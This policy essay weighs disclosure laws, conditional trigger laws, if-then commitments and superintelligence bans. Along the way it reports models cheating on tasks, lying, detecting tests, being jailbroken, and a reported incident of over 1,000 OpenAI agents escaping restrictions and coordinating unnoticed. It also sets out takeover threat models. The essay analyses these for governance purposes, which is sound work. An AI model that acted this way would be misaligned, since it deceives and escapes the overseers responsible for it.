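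The public version of a report can be more reassuring than the internal one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the internal version of the company's August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, so readers learned that the missing examples mattered.

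The redactions were much heavier in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up its research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but readers cannot check much of the argument for themselves.

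Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for AI-driven research, and in August it reported that the risk from its models was low. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic said the factor was probably below two but plausibly higher. A legislator who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was more certain that the factor was below two than it really was.

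Anthropic has a reasonable case for some secrecy. If its researchers have found ways to use AI to improve AI, publishing them could help every competitor do the same, which would make the risk worse. METR judged the redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access, says that, except where marked, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But the facts a legislature most needs about this kind of risk are often the ones competitors would most like to have.

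State law doesn't solve this problem, because SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must keep the original for five years and describe, as far as possible, what kind of material it removed and why. METR was able to give its readers a similar description in November.

One compromise is to show officials the full evidence in confidence. A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted November assessment. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, while accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, December 4, asking for a confidential copy within a week. So far METR, a private nonprofit, has seen more of the evidence than the committee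 has. Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they have few practical ways to enforce a demand against an American company.

A company can also end voluntary access whenever it wants. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to give AISI its latest model for testing, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let AISI test its new models. Anthropic, at least, had restored access by December, when AISI was publishing results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. But a government that depends on goodwill can't count on access when a model is most worrying.

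Outside scrutiny may soon become more regular in the US. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29. The commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

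Financial auditors apply accounting standards. Without similar standards, an AI auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures but has no agreed way to judge whether those procedures are any good. The usefulness of AI audits will also depend heavily on whether auditors can report their findings to anyone other than the company that hired them.

### Whether disclosure is enough

The main objection to these laws is that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to "adequately address the risks" of frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, makes this objection in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

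This is a fair description of the state laws, but not of every law in the world. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, so European officials can ask whether a developer has done enough. Among the state laws, SB 53 allows fines for a developer that breaks its own framework or makes materially misleading statements about it, but the developer largely decides what the framework promises. Suppose a company wrote that it would release a model able to give novices substantial help with a bioweapon, as long as it monitored its users. If it published that policy and followed it, it would have complied with its framework, however reckless the policy was.

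The company could also change the policy. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. According to ARI, the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the last two years. Fines for broken promises may encourage vaguer ones, because a company that promises less is less likely to be fined.

A developer also usually decides whether it has reached its own thresholds. METR thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed one by July 2026. About four months later, on November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Both positions may be honest readings of uncertain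 evidence, but a disclosure law would not have given METR's assessment any legal effect.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that nobody yet knows which safety practices are adequate. Even METR's reviewers, who are specialists with unusual access, have agreed with a company's conclusion while finding its evidence too weak to prove it. A state official with less access and expertise could easily have required the wrong safeguards. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies. If most developers run a test and one does not, a court hearing a negligence claim could treat the omission as a sign of carelessness, though lawsuits would do little about the largest disasters.

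This reply is a good reason to start with disclosure but a less convincing reason to stop there, because some practices are plainly inadequate even if nobody can define the best ones. SB 1047's unreasonable-risk standard would have let a court deal with those practices without a list of approved safeguards, and SB 53 gives the state no equivalent.

ARI would have the government set binding standards and test models against them before release. The government would also do the independent checking at first, because ARI thinks a private market for this work does not yet exist. This would answer the objection about adequacy, but the legislature would have to give officials much more power based on the evidence available today.

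Casper and colleagues would rather base the case for stronger rules on the evidence. They acknowledge that this depends on people acting on what they learn. A legislature that passes only a disclosure law may receive clear evidence of danger and then have to start on another bill. Meanwhile, the developer can still release the model as long as it has filed the right documents.

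## The case for rules passed now that take effect when conditions are met

A legislature can avoid starting over by voting on its response before the evidence arrives. It passes a law whose duties take effect only when a stated condition, called a *trigger*, is met. People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can support the same law, because those who think the condition is decades away should expect the law to impose very little burden until then.

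### Triggers, sliding scales and decision trees

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, proposes three tools for writing such laws:

- A trigger switches a rule on at a set point. For example, once models reached a chosen benchmark, developers could no longer train them on research about human weaknesses such as herd behavior.
- A sliding scale tightens a rule by degrees. The more capable a chatbot became, the more of its reasoning it would have to show.
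- A decision tree sets different rules for different futures. If AI destroyed jobs, unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich would rise. If it created them, workers would get better sick leave and companies would get fewer subsidies.

Skladany claims three benefits, one of which is that legislators could deal with a problem while it is small. This answers Collingridge's worry about entrenched technologies, provided legislators can guess roughly what the problem will be. Dickinson's knowledge problem is worse here, since a legislature probably knows even less about the AI of 2030 than about today's. But a wrong guess does less damage in a conditional law than in an ordinary one, because the rule never takes effect if its condition is never met. The danger is that the condition is met and the prescribed response turns out to be a mistake.

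Skladany also thinks that planning for several futures would make legislators consider each one more carefully. This may be optimistic. Politicians risk little by voting for a rule that may never apply, so it may get less scrutiny than one that starts next year.

The last benefit is stability: AI companies would know in advance how the law would treat what they built. But Skladany reassures legislators that they could change the rules at any time, and the more often they did so, the less companies could rely on the rules.

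Most of his examples concern jobs, education and children, where governments already collect statistics. He says much less about catastrophic risk. He wants legislators to consider future bans on some models, perhaps including ones that design biological agents and use robots to make them. But he leaves the milestones for others to work out.

### Trigger laws on abortion, Medicaid and rent

In the Financial Times' *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, Skladany points out that US states have already passed trigger laws on abortion, Medicaid and rent control. These laws usually refer to an official act or an official number.

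In 2021, Texas passed a ban on most abortions that would take effect 30 days after the US Supreme Court issued a judgment overruling all or part of *Roe v. Wade*. The Court announced its decision on June 24, 2022, and issued the formal judgment on July 26, so the ban began on August 25. Mississippi's ban instead took effect ten days after the state attorney general published a finding that the Court had overruled *Roe* and would probably uphold the ban.

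Medicaid is the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The federal government pays 90% of the cost of covering the adults whom many states added to the program after 2010, and Illinois is one of several states whose law ends that coverage if the federal share falls below 90%. A 1974 New York law lets a city declare a housing emergency, and so regulate rents, only if no more than 5% of the homes concerned are vacant.

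It is easy to tell when a court has ruled or the Medicaid percentage has changed, because a judgment has a date and the federal government sets the percentage itself. The vacancy rate is closer to the kind of condition an AI law would need, because it has to be measured by survey and landlords can dispute the method. But people don't agree on when a model can do most of a scientist's job the way they broadly agree on what an empty apartment is.

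### Preparing for disasters with no track record

Dormant laws seem best suited to harms that are too rare to study and too large to learn from afterwards. In the *Washington University Law Review*, Noam Kolt calls such harms from AI "algorithmic black swans". He borrows the term from Nassim Taleb, who used "black swan" for an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain in hindsight, such as the 2008 financial crisis.

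Kolt does not expect companies to prepare for these events on their own, because they are under pressure to outpace their competitors and most of the harm would fall on others. Legislators tend to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify.

Kolt offers five principles. Governments should try to anticipate large-scale harm, use a varied mix of measures that are unlikely to fail together, choose measures they can scale up, keep experimenting, and give the worst outcomes more weight when comparing costs and benefits. A conditional law fits the principle about scaling particularly well, because its duties can grow with the danger. But legislators have to specify the trigger in advance, which they can't do for a disaster nobody foresaw. Kolt's advice to use a mix of measures is therefore also a reason not to rely on triggers alone.

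Anderljung, Kolt and 22 colleagues set out an early version of this anticipatory approach in 2023. They gave three reasons for acting before a dangerous model exists. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly beyond their developers' control. If all three are right, a legislature that waits for a dangerous model to appear before starting work will probably act too late.

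The group wanted a process for setting safety standards, some way to enforce them (possibly including licenses), and registration and reporting so that regulators could see what was being built. Each model's risk assessment would determine whether the developer could release it freely, with safeguards or not at all. The developer would repeat the assessment if important new information emerged. This is also conditional regulation, but regulators would revise the conditions as they learned, whereas Skladany would have the legislature write them into the statute.

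### If-then commitments

AI companies tried the idea before any legislature did, through *if-then commitments*. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

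His main example is a model that could coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If the model would give that person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10%, the developer must make sure that determined users cannot get the advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it.

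The ideal test would be to give people like this a laboratory and the model and count how many produced and released a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could ask volunteers to do similar work with a harmless pathogen, but this is slow and expensive, so they mostly give the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering these questions is much easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. To allow for this, a commitment can include a buffer, so that the safeguards start when the tests suggest the capability is near.

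Karnofsky acknowledges that if-then commitments suit sudden disasters better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He doesn't expect voluntary promises to hold back companies that see a large commercial opportunity. He also thinks an early promise can include an escape clause in case a less careful rival is about to pull ahead. In 2024 he considered it too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments, but he imagined that regulators might have proven ones to copy in "two or so years".

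Skladany likes the idea but considers the voluntary version insufficient because it does not cover every company, carries no penalties and lets private firms decide how much safety is enough. Anthropic had similarly described its own policy as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute, in *The case for targeted regulation*.

### How Anthropic's commitments fared

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy had some success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and in May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic wasn't sure that its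 models had reached the threshold that required these safeguards, but a buffer is meant to make a company act before it is sure.

In February 2026 the company dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement:

- The thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
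- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly did not happen.
- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND report had said that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

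Competition also mattered. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy does include some commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident that its rivals are doing the same. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments could be trusted.

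A law would deal with some of these problems. It would bind every developer within its reach, which would remove much of the worry about domestic rivals, and a government could help with security in ways that a company can't. Repealing it would also take a public vote. But a law would not make an ambiguous test result clear. If anything, ambiguity would be a bigger problem under a law. Anthropic could choose to be cautious when it was unsure, but a developer that opposed a legal duty could use the same uncertainty to argue that the duty did not apply.

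Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research shows how hard it can be to word a condition clearly. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress in AI capabilities or more productive researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant faster progress in capabilities. That correction took less than six weeks, and a legislature usually needs longer to amend a law.

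Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective computing power, a year at double the rate is equivalent to an increase of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

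Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, in a statement that relied on the word "expect" (*Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's securities filings had changed over the previous two weeks. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened. The day before the announcement, it said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. That is compatible with the announcement, which was about the expected pace of research and not about a single model.

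A trigger based on expected progress does not have to wait for measurements, which can arrive late and be too imprecise to settle a close case. The filing described much of the evidence as "derived from lagging indicators", meaning that by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. By METR's calculation, Anthropic's private August report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. If a statute had required an observed factor of two, whether it took effect would have depended on a difference of 0.03 in an estimate that is far less precise than that.

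The disadvantage is that outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts. Declaring that it had met the threshold also had fairly minor consequences for Anthropic. In its policy, the company lists steps it plans to take at that point, such as better security research and monitoring, but says it cannot commit unilaterally to the more demanding measures it recommends for the whole industry. If the announcement had legally required Anthropic to stop training its next model, the company would have had a strong reason to expect less acceleration.

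### A trigger for automated research

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that automated research could make biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks worse. Suppose a legislature wanted extra safeguards once AI was doing most of a developer's research. It might pass a clause like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

- The condition is that AI systems led more than half of a large frontier developer's research and development work in each of two consecutive quarters.
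- To measure this, an independent evaluator takes a random sample of 400 tasks completed in the quarter, giving larger tasks a proportionally greater chance of selection. AI led a task if it chose the approach and did the work, while a person at most approved the result.
- The duty is to log everything that AI systems do in developing new models and to show the logs to an independent evaluator. The developer may not train a model with more computing power than its largest existing one until the evaluator confirms that the logs are complete.
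- The deadline for reporting the result is 15 days after the second quarter ends. The duty begins 90 days after that.

The logging requirement resembles Anthropic's plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior. The random sample is included because the obvious alternatives, autonomy tests and small staff surveys, are poor. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic fell back on a survey of 16 staff because its models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests.

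Even a sample of 400 has a margin of error of about five percentage points. If AI really led 52% of the work, more than one in five such samples would put its share at half or less, and the developer would have about a 40% chance of avoiding the trigger in its first two quarters. A larger sample would reduce this error but would not resolve what counts as leading a task.

The clause could take effect too early. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research could go at most twice as fast. The gain could be far smaller if the work also had to wait for computing power. If AI led mainly routine tasks, the developer might have to delay a useful model even though its research had barely sped up.

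Triggering the duty too late could be worse. Under the same assumptions, research could go at most twice as fast when AI does 50% of the work, but up to ten times as fast when it does 90%. Suppose AI's share passed 50% on January 1. The second quarter would end on June 30, the report would be due on July 15, and the duty would begin on October 13. In those nine months AI's share could rise well above half, and the developer could finish training the model the legislature wanted to slow down. Adding "or expects to" would start the duty earlier, but only if the developer made an honest forecast or somebody else could make a good one.

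The clause might never take effect, for several reasons. A developer could have an employee pick the approach from a list the AI had written, so that a person formally led the task. It could move the automated work to a separate company that the law did not cover. AI could also produce a few ideas that greatly sped up research while people still led most of the tasks. The developer would then be following the rules honestly, but the clause would be using the wrong measure. Finally, the legislature could lose its nerve and postpone the trigger, as Congress repeatedly postponed the end of the learning period for spaceflight.

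*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* gives a reason to worry that people won't act when the conditions they set are met. It describes a promise someone might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if a system showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behavior. Models have since shown such behavior, and developers have not paused. But the example also shows the risk of loose wording. A statute with that trigger would have halted work over chatbots that millions of people went on to use without a catastrophe, and the legislature might well have repealed it before it was needed.

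How much these errors matter depends on what the law requires. Keeping logs is fairly cheap, so a legislature could require it when AI leads a quarter of the work, or immediately, and accept some false alarms. Anthropic similarly writes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Stopping a training run is expensive, so legislators would reasonably want stronger evidence before requiring it. But under a trigger law, the developer can keep training while people argue about whether the condition has been met. Anyone who thinks a single mistake could be irreversible will find that hard to accept.

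## The case for forbidding advanced systems until they are shown to be safe

People who take that view would reverse the default by forbidding developers to build the most advanced systems until somebody had shown them to be safe. They worry most about *superintelligence*, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. Nobody has built it, but many AI companies say they are trying to.

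### An argument from irreversible harm

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, has been warning about superintelligence for about two decades. Four of its researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make the case for halting work on it. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

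1. If AI systems took control from people, people could not take it back.
2. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe.
3. Nobody can yet tell, by testing or by looking inside it, how such a system would behave in a new situation.
4. Even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.
5. So nobody should build superintelligence until these problems are solved.

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even an unprecedented cyberattack, war or engineered disease. But if AI systems permanently disempowered people, nobody could correct the mistake. The systems might kill people to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that did not require human survival. This outcome would clearly be irreversible, but someone can accept that and still think it very unlikely.

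The claim that nobody knows how to prevent it starts from how developers make AI. They train a model rather than write its behavior line by line. Training sets billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues also point out that developers have yet to solve even much easier problems, since users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie. Sen. Bernie Sanders, whose bill is discussed below, cites an incident at OpenAI. According to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 AI agents at the company had found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break its restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

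Such failures are good evidence that developers do not reliably control their current models. They are weaker evidence that developers will still lack control when superintelligence is within reach, and Scher and colleagues say they offer general intuitions on this point, not a full defence. But the argument depends only on the more modest claim that nobody has a reliable method of control today.

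Testing can't yet make up for this. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and evaluators can't safely run the most important test, which would be to give a system a real opportunity to seize control and see what it does.

The argument depends heavily on the 10% figure. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million has much less reason to accept the argument, and there is no track record to show which estimate is better.

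If nobody can show that a superintelligent system is safe, a law that requires developers to do so is effectively a ban until the science improves. Supporters accept this. Scher and colleagues say the halt could last decades.

### Bans, pauses and prior approval

A *ban* forbids a kind of system until the legislature repeals it. A *pause* stops work until a stated date or event. *Prior approval* lets a developer go ahead once it has satisfied an authority. People often use these words loosely, but the differences matter because they determine whether work can resume only after a new vote, after an agency finishes its rules, or after a developer produces good enough evidence.

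The best-known demand is a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the idea. Early signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have now signed. The statement does not name anyone to decide when scientists have reached a consensus. Even after they reached one, the prohibition could stay in place for lack of strong public support.

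ControlAI, a campaign group that started in Britain and briefs legislators, wants national laws against developing superintelligence and international agreements modelled on those for nuclear weapons (Andrea, 2026). More than 100 British parliamentarians support its campaign, but the statement they backed is milder. García Martínez quotes it in full in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The statement warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security and asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which a parliamentarian could support while opposing a ban.

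MIRI's researchers propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would forbid any new training run above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unregulated. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and training some models already in use took more computation than it would allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

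In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing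 nuclear weapons.

The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who could prolong it by leaving the department's posts empty or shorten it by rushing out weak rules. For now this is hypothetical. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, found that the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, though Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

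Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, shares many of Sanders's worries. He thinks a temporary pause may be necessary and an AI agency certainly is, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes the bill's permanent ban, which only Congress could lift. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that would let developers build more powerful general systems once they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had enough control. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a reason to work on safety, whereas under a permanent ban even a company that solved the problem would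 have to wait for Congress.

### The precautionary principle

In a Senate speech in early December 2026, Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He argued that the government would investigate a company whose toy had injured children and shut down a restaurant whose food had made people sick. In both examples, the harm has already happened. Drug regulation is closer to what he wants, since a company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it.

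The idea behind "safe rather than sorry" is the *precautionary principle*, which became prominent in environmental law. Under its weak form, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Almost nobody objects to that, but it doesn't require a government to forbid anything. The case for banning superintelligence needs something like the stronger form, which a group of scientists and activists endorsed at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in 1998. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to do something that may be dangerous.

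Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle fails because it gives no guidance, not because it is too cautious. Every option carries risks. A government that tests new drugs very cautiously protects people from side effects but lets others die while they wait. If the principle forbids every act that might do serious harm, it forbids both approving a drug and delaying it. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle guides them only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

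Building superintelligence might be catastrophic, but forbidding it might let people die of diseases it could have helped cure, or let a hostile country build it first. Someone who invokes precaution against only one of these dangers has not explained why the others don't count.

Sunstein himself partly accepts the best reply. In a 2006 article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he argued that when a loss would be irreversible, it can be worth giving something up to keep options open until people know more, as an investor pays for the right to decide later. A society can put off building superintelligence for 20 years and still build it then, but it can't go back after building it and losing control.

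Suppose that building an advanced AI system now carries a 10% chance of permanent catastrophe, and that 20 years of research would cut this to 5%. By a simple expected-value calculation, waiting is worthwhile if the benefits lost to the delay are worth less than 5% of everything the catastrophe would destroy. That could justify giving up very large benefits. But if the chance is one in a million to begin with, waiting can gain at most a millionth of that value. Irreversibility makes the harm much worse, but deciding whether to wait still requires an estimate of how likely the harm is.

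Without such an estimate, anyone could stop any project by imagining a way for it to end the world. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists could answer that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Nobody has an equally reassuring argument about superintelligence, which seems a fair reason to take fears about it more seriously.

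Waiting can also do irreversible harm. People could die during a pause whom advanced AI might have saved, and a global surveillance system built to enforce the pause might be hard to dismantle. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the present course is worse.

### Blinding lasers, cloned babies and embryos

Governments have sometimes forbidden a technology before anyone was using it. Three examples are often cited, and all three lines have largely held.

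By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could blind soldiers from a distance. The International Committee of the Red Cross had been bringing experts together to discuss them since 1989. Governments had good evidence of the danger because doctors knew from accidents that a laser could permanently destroy part of the retina. In 1995 China was offering a portable laser for sale and the US Army was close to buying one of its own. That October, states agreed on a protocol that prohibits using or transferring, but not developing, laser weapons *specifically designed* to blind people permanently. Armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, even though these could blind someone by accident. More than 100 countries have joined the protocol, and no army is known to have made regular use of blinding lasers in war.

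Human cloning became a political issue in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only success in 277 attempts, and cloned animals often died before or soon after birth. Legislators therefore had strong evidence that trying to clone humans would be dangerous, and many thought it would be wrong even if it were safe.

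In November 2001 the High Court held that the 1990 act Britain had relied on to prevent human cloning did not cover cloned embryos. The act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and scientists make cloned embryos without it. Within three weeks Parliament passed a new act making it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any method other than fertilisation. Many other countries also banned reproductive cloning. The US Congress did not, because its members could not agree whether to ban cloning for research as well. Even so, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, which suggests that the medical danger and the lack of demand may have mattered as much as the bans.

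The 14-day limit on embryo research came from a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The government set it up in 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. In 1984 the committee recommended letting scientists study human embryos under license for up to 14 days. At about that time the *primitive streak* appears, the first trace of the body's layout, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins. Biologists could tell the committee when this happened, but not whether it mattered morally. Warnock wanted a limit that everyone could understand and check, and a fixed number of days met both requirements. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, with criminal penalties and a licensing authority.

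For the next quarter of a century the limit hardly restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Since then more scientists have asked for a longer limit, and in 2024 Britain's regulator recommended extending it to 28 days.

In these cases officials could check something fairly specific, such as a weapon's design, a medical procedure or a number of days. The bans also left people with most of what they wanted. Armies could still use lasers, couples could have fertility treatment, and scientists could study early embryos. Superintelligence has no agreed physical sign, and developers would reach it by continuing the work they already do. Developers also want superintelligence far more than most scientists wanted to clone a baby.

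The 14-day limit on embryo research was easiest to accept while nobody could exceed it, which is a reason to set a limit on superintelligence before anyone can build it. But an early ban can fail if the technology has military value. In 1899 a group of states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. The ban came up for renewal in 1907, when aircraft were improving quickly. France and Germany did not sign, and both bombed cities in the First World War.

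A ban on superintelligence may be easier to enforce than a ban on cloning in one respect. Training a frontier model currently takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, whereas a rogue doctor could attempt cloning in a small clinic. But the older bans could tolerate a few violations, even if one cloned baby would have been a scandal. There might be no chance to recover from a single uncontrolled superintelligence.

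### Lost benefits, rival countries and vague definitions

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower prices because of predictions about what AI might become. ITIF (2026) wants safety research to proceed alongside more capable AI. Casar replies that his bill would not pause all AI systems, and the Future of Life Institute thinks AI tools could do a great deal of good without superintelligence. These replies are persuasive to the extent that existing and specialised models can provide the benefits. But a limit on computing power applies whatever a model is for, and if only much more general systems could cure some diseases, many people would die of them during a delay of decades. Supporters would then have to argue that reducing the risk justifies those deaths.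 Scher and colleagues do accept that their treaty would give up beneficial capabilities.

ITIF also argues that China would keep developing advanced AI if the United States stopped. MIRI's researchers largely agree. They estimate that a US pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that even a US-China pact would gain perhaps a couple of years if it were not enforced in other countries. They therefore want a global treaty, with inspectors at any site holding more than 16 top-end chips of the kind sold in 2025 (about $500,000 worth). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it was "truly global", though he thinks this unlikely.

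The Sanders bill would direct the government to seek such agreements but would start the American pause immediately. Its supporters could reply that if nobody can control superintelligence, China would gain nothing by building it first. That argument works for superintelligence but is weaker for systems just short of it, which a government might be able to control and use for military or economic advantage. The pause would cover many of those systems too.

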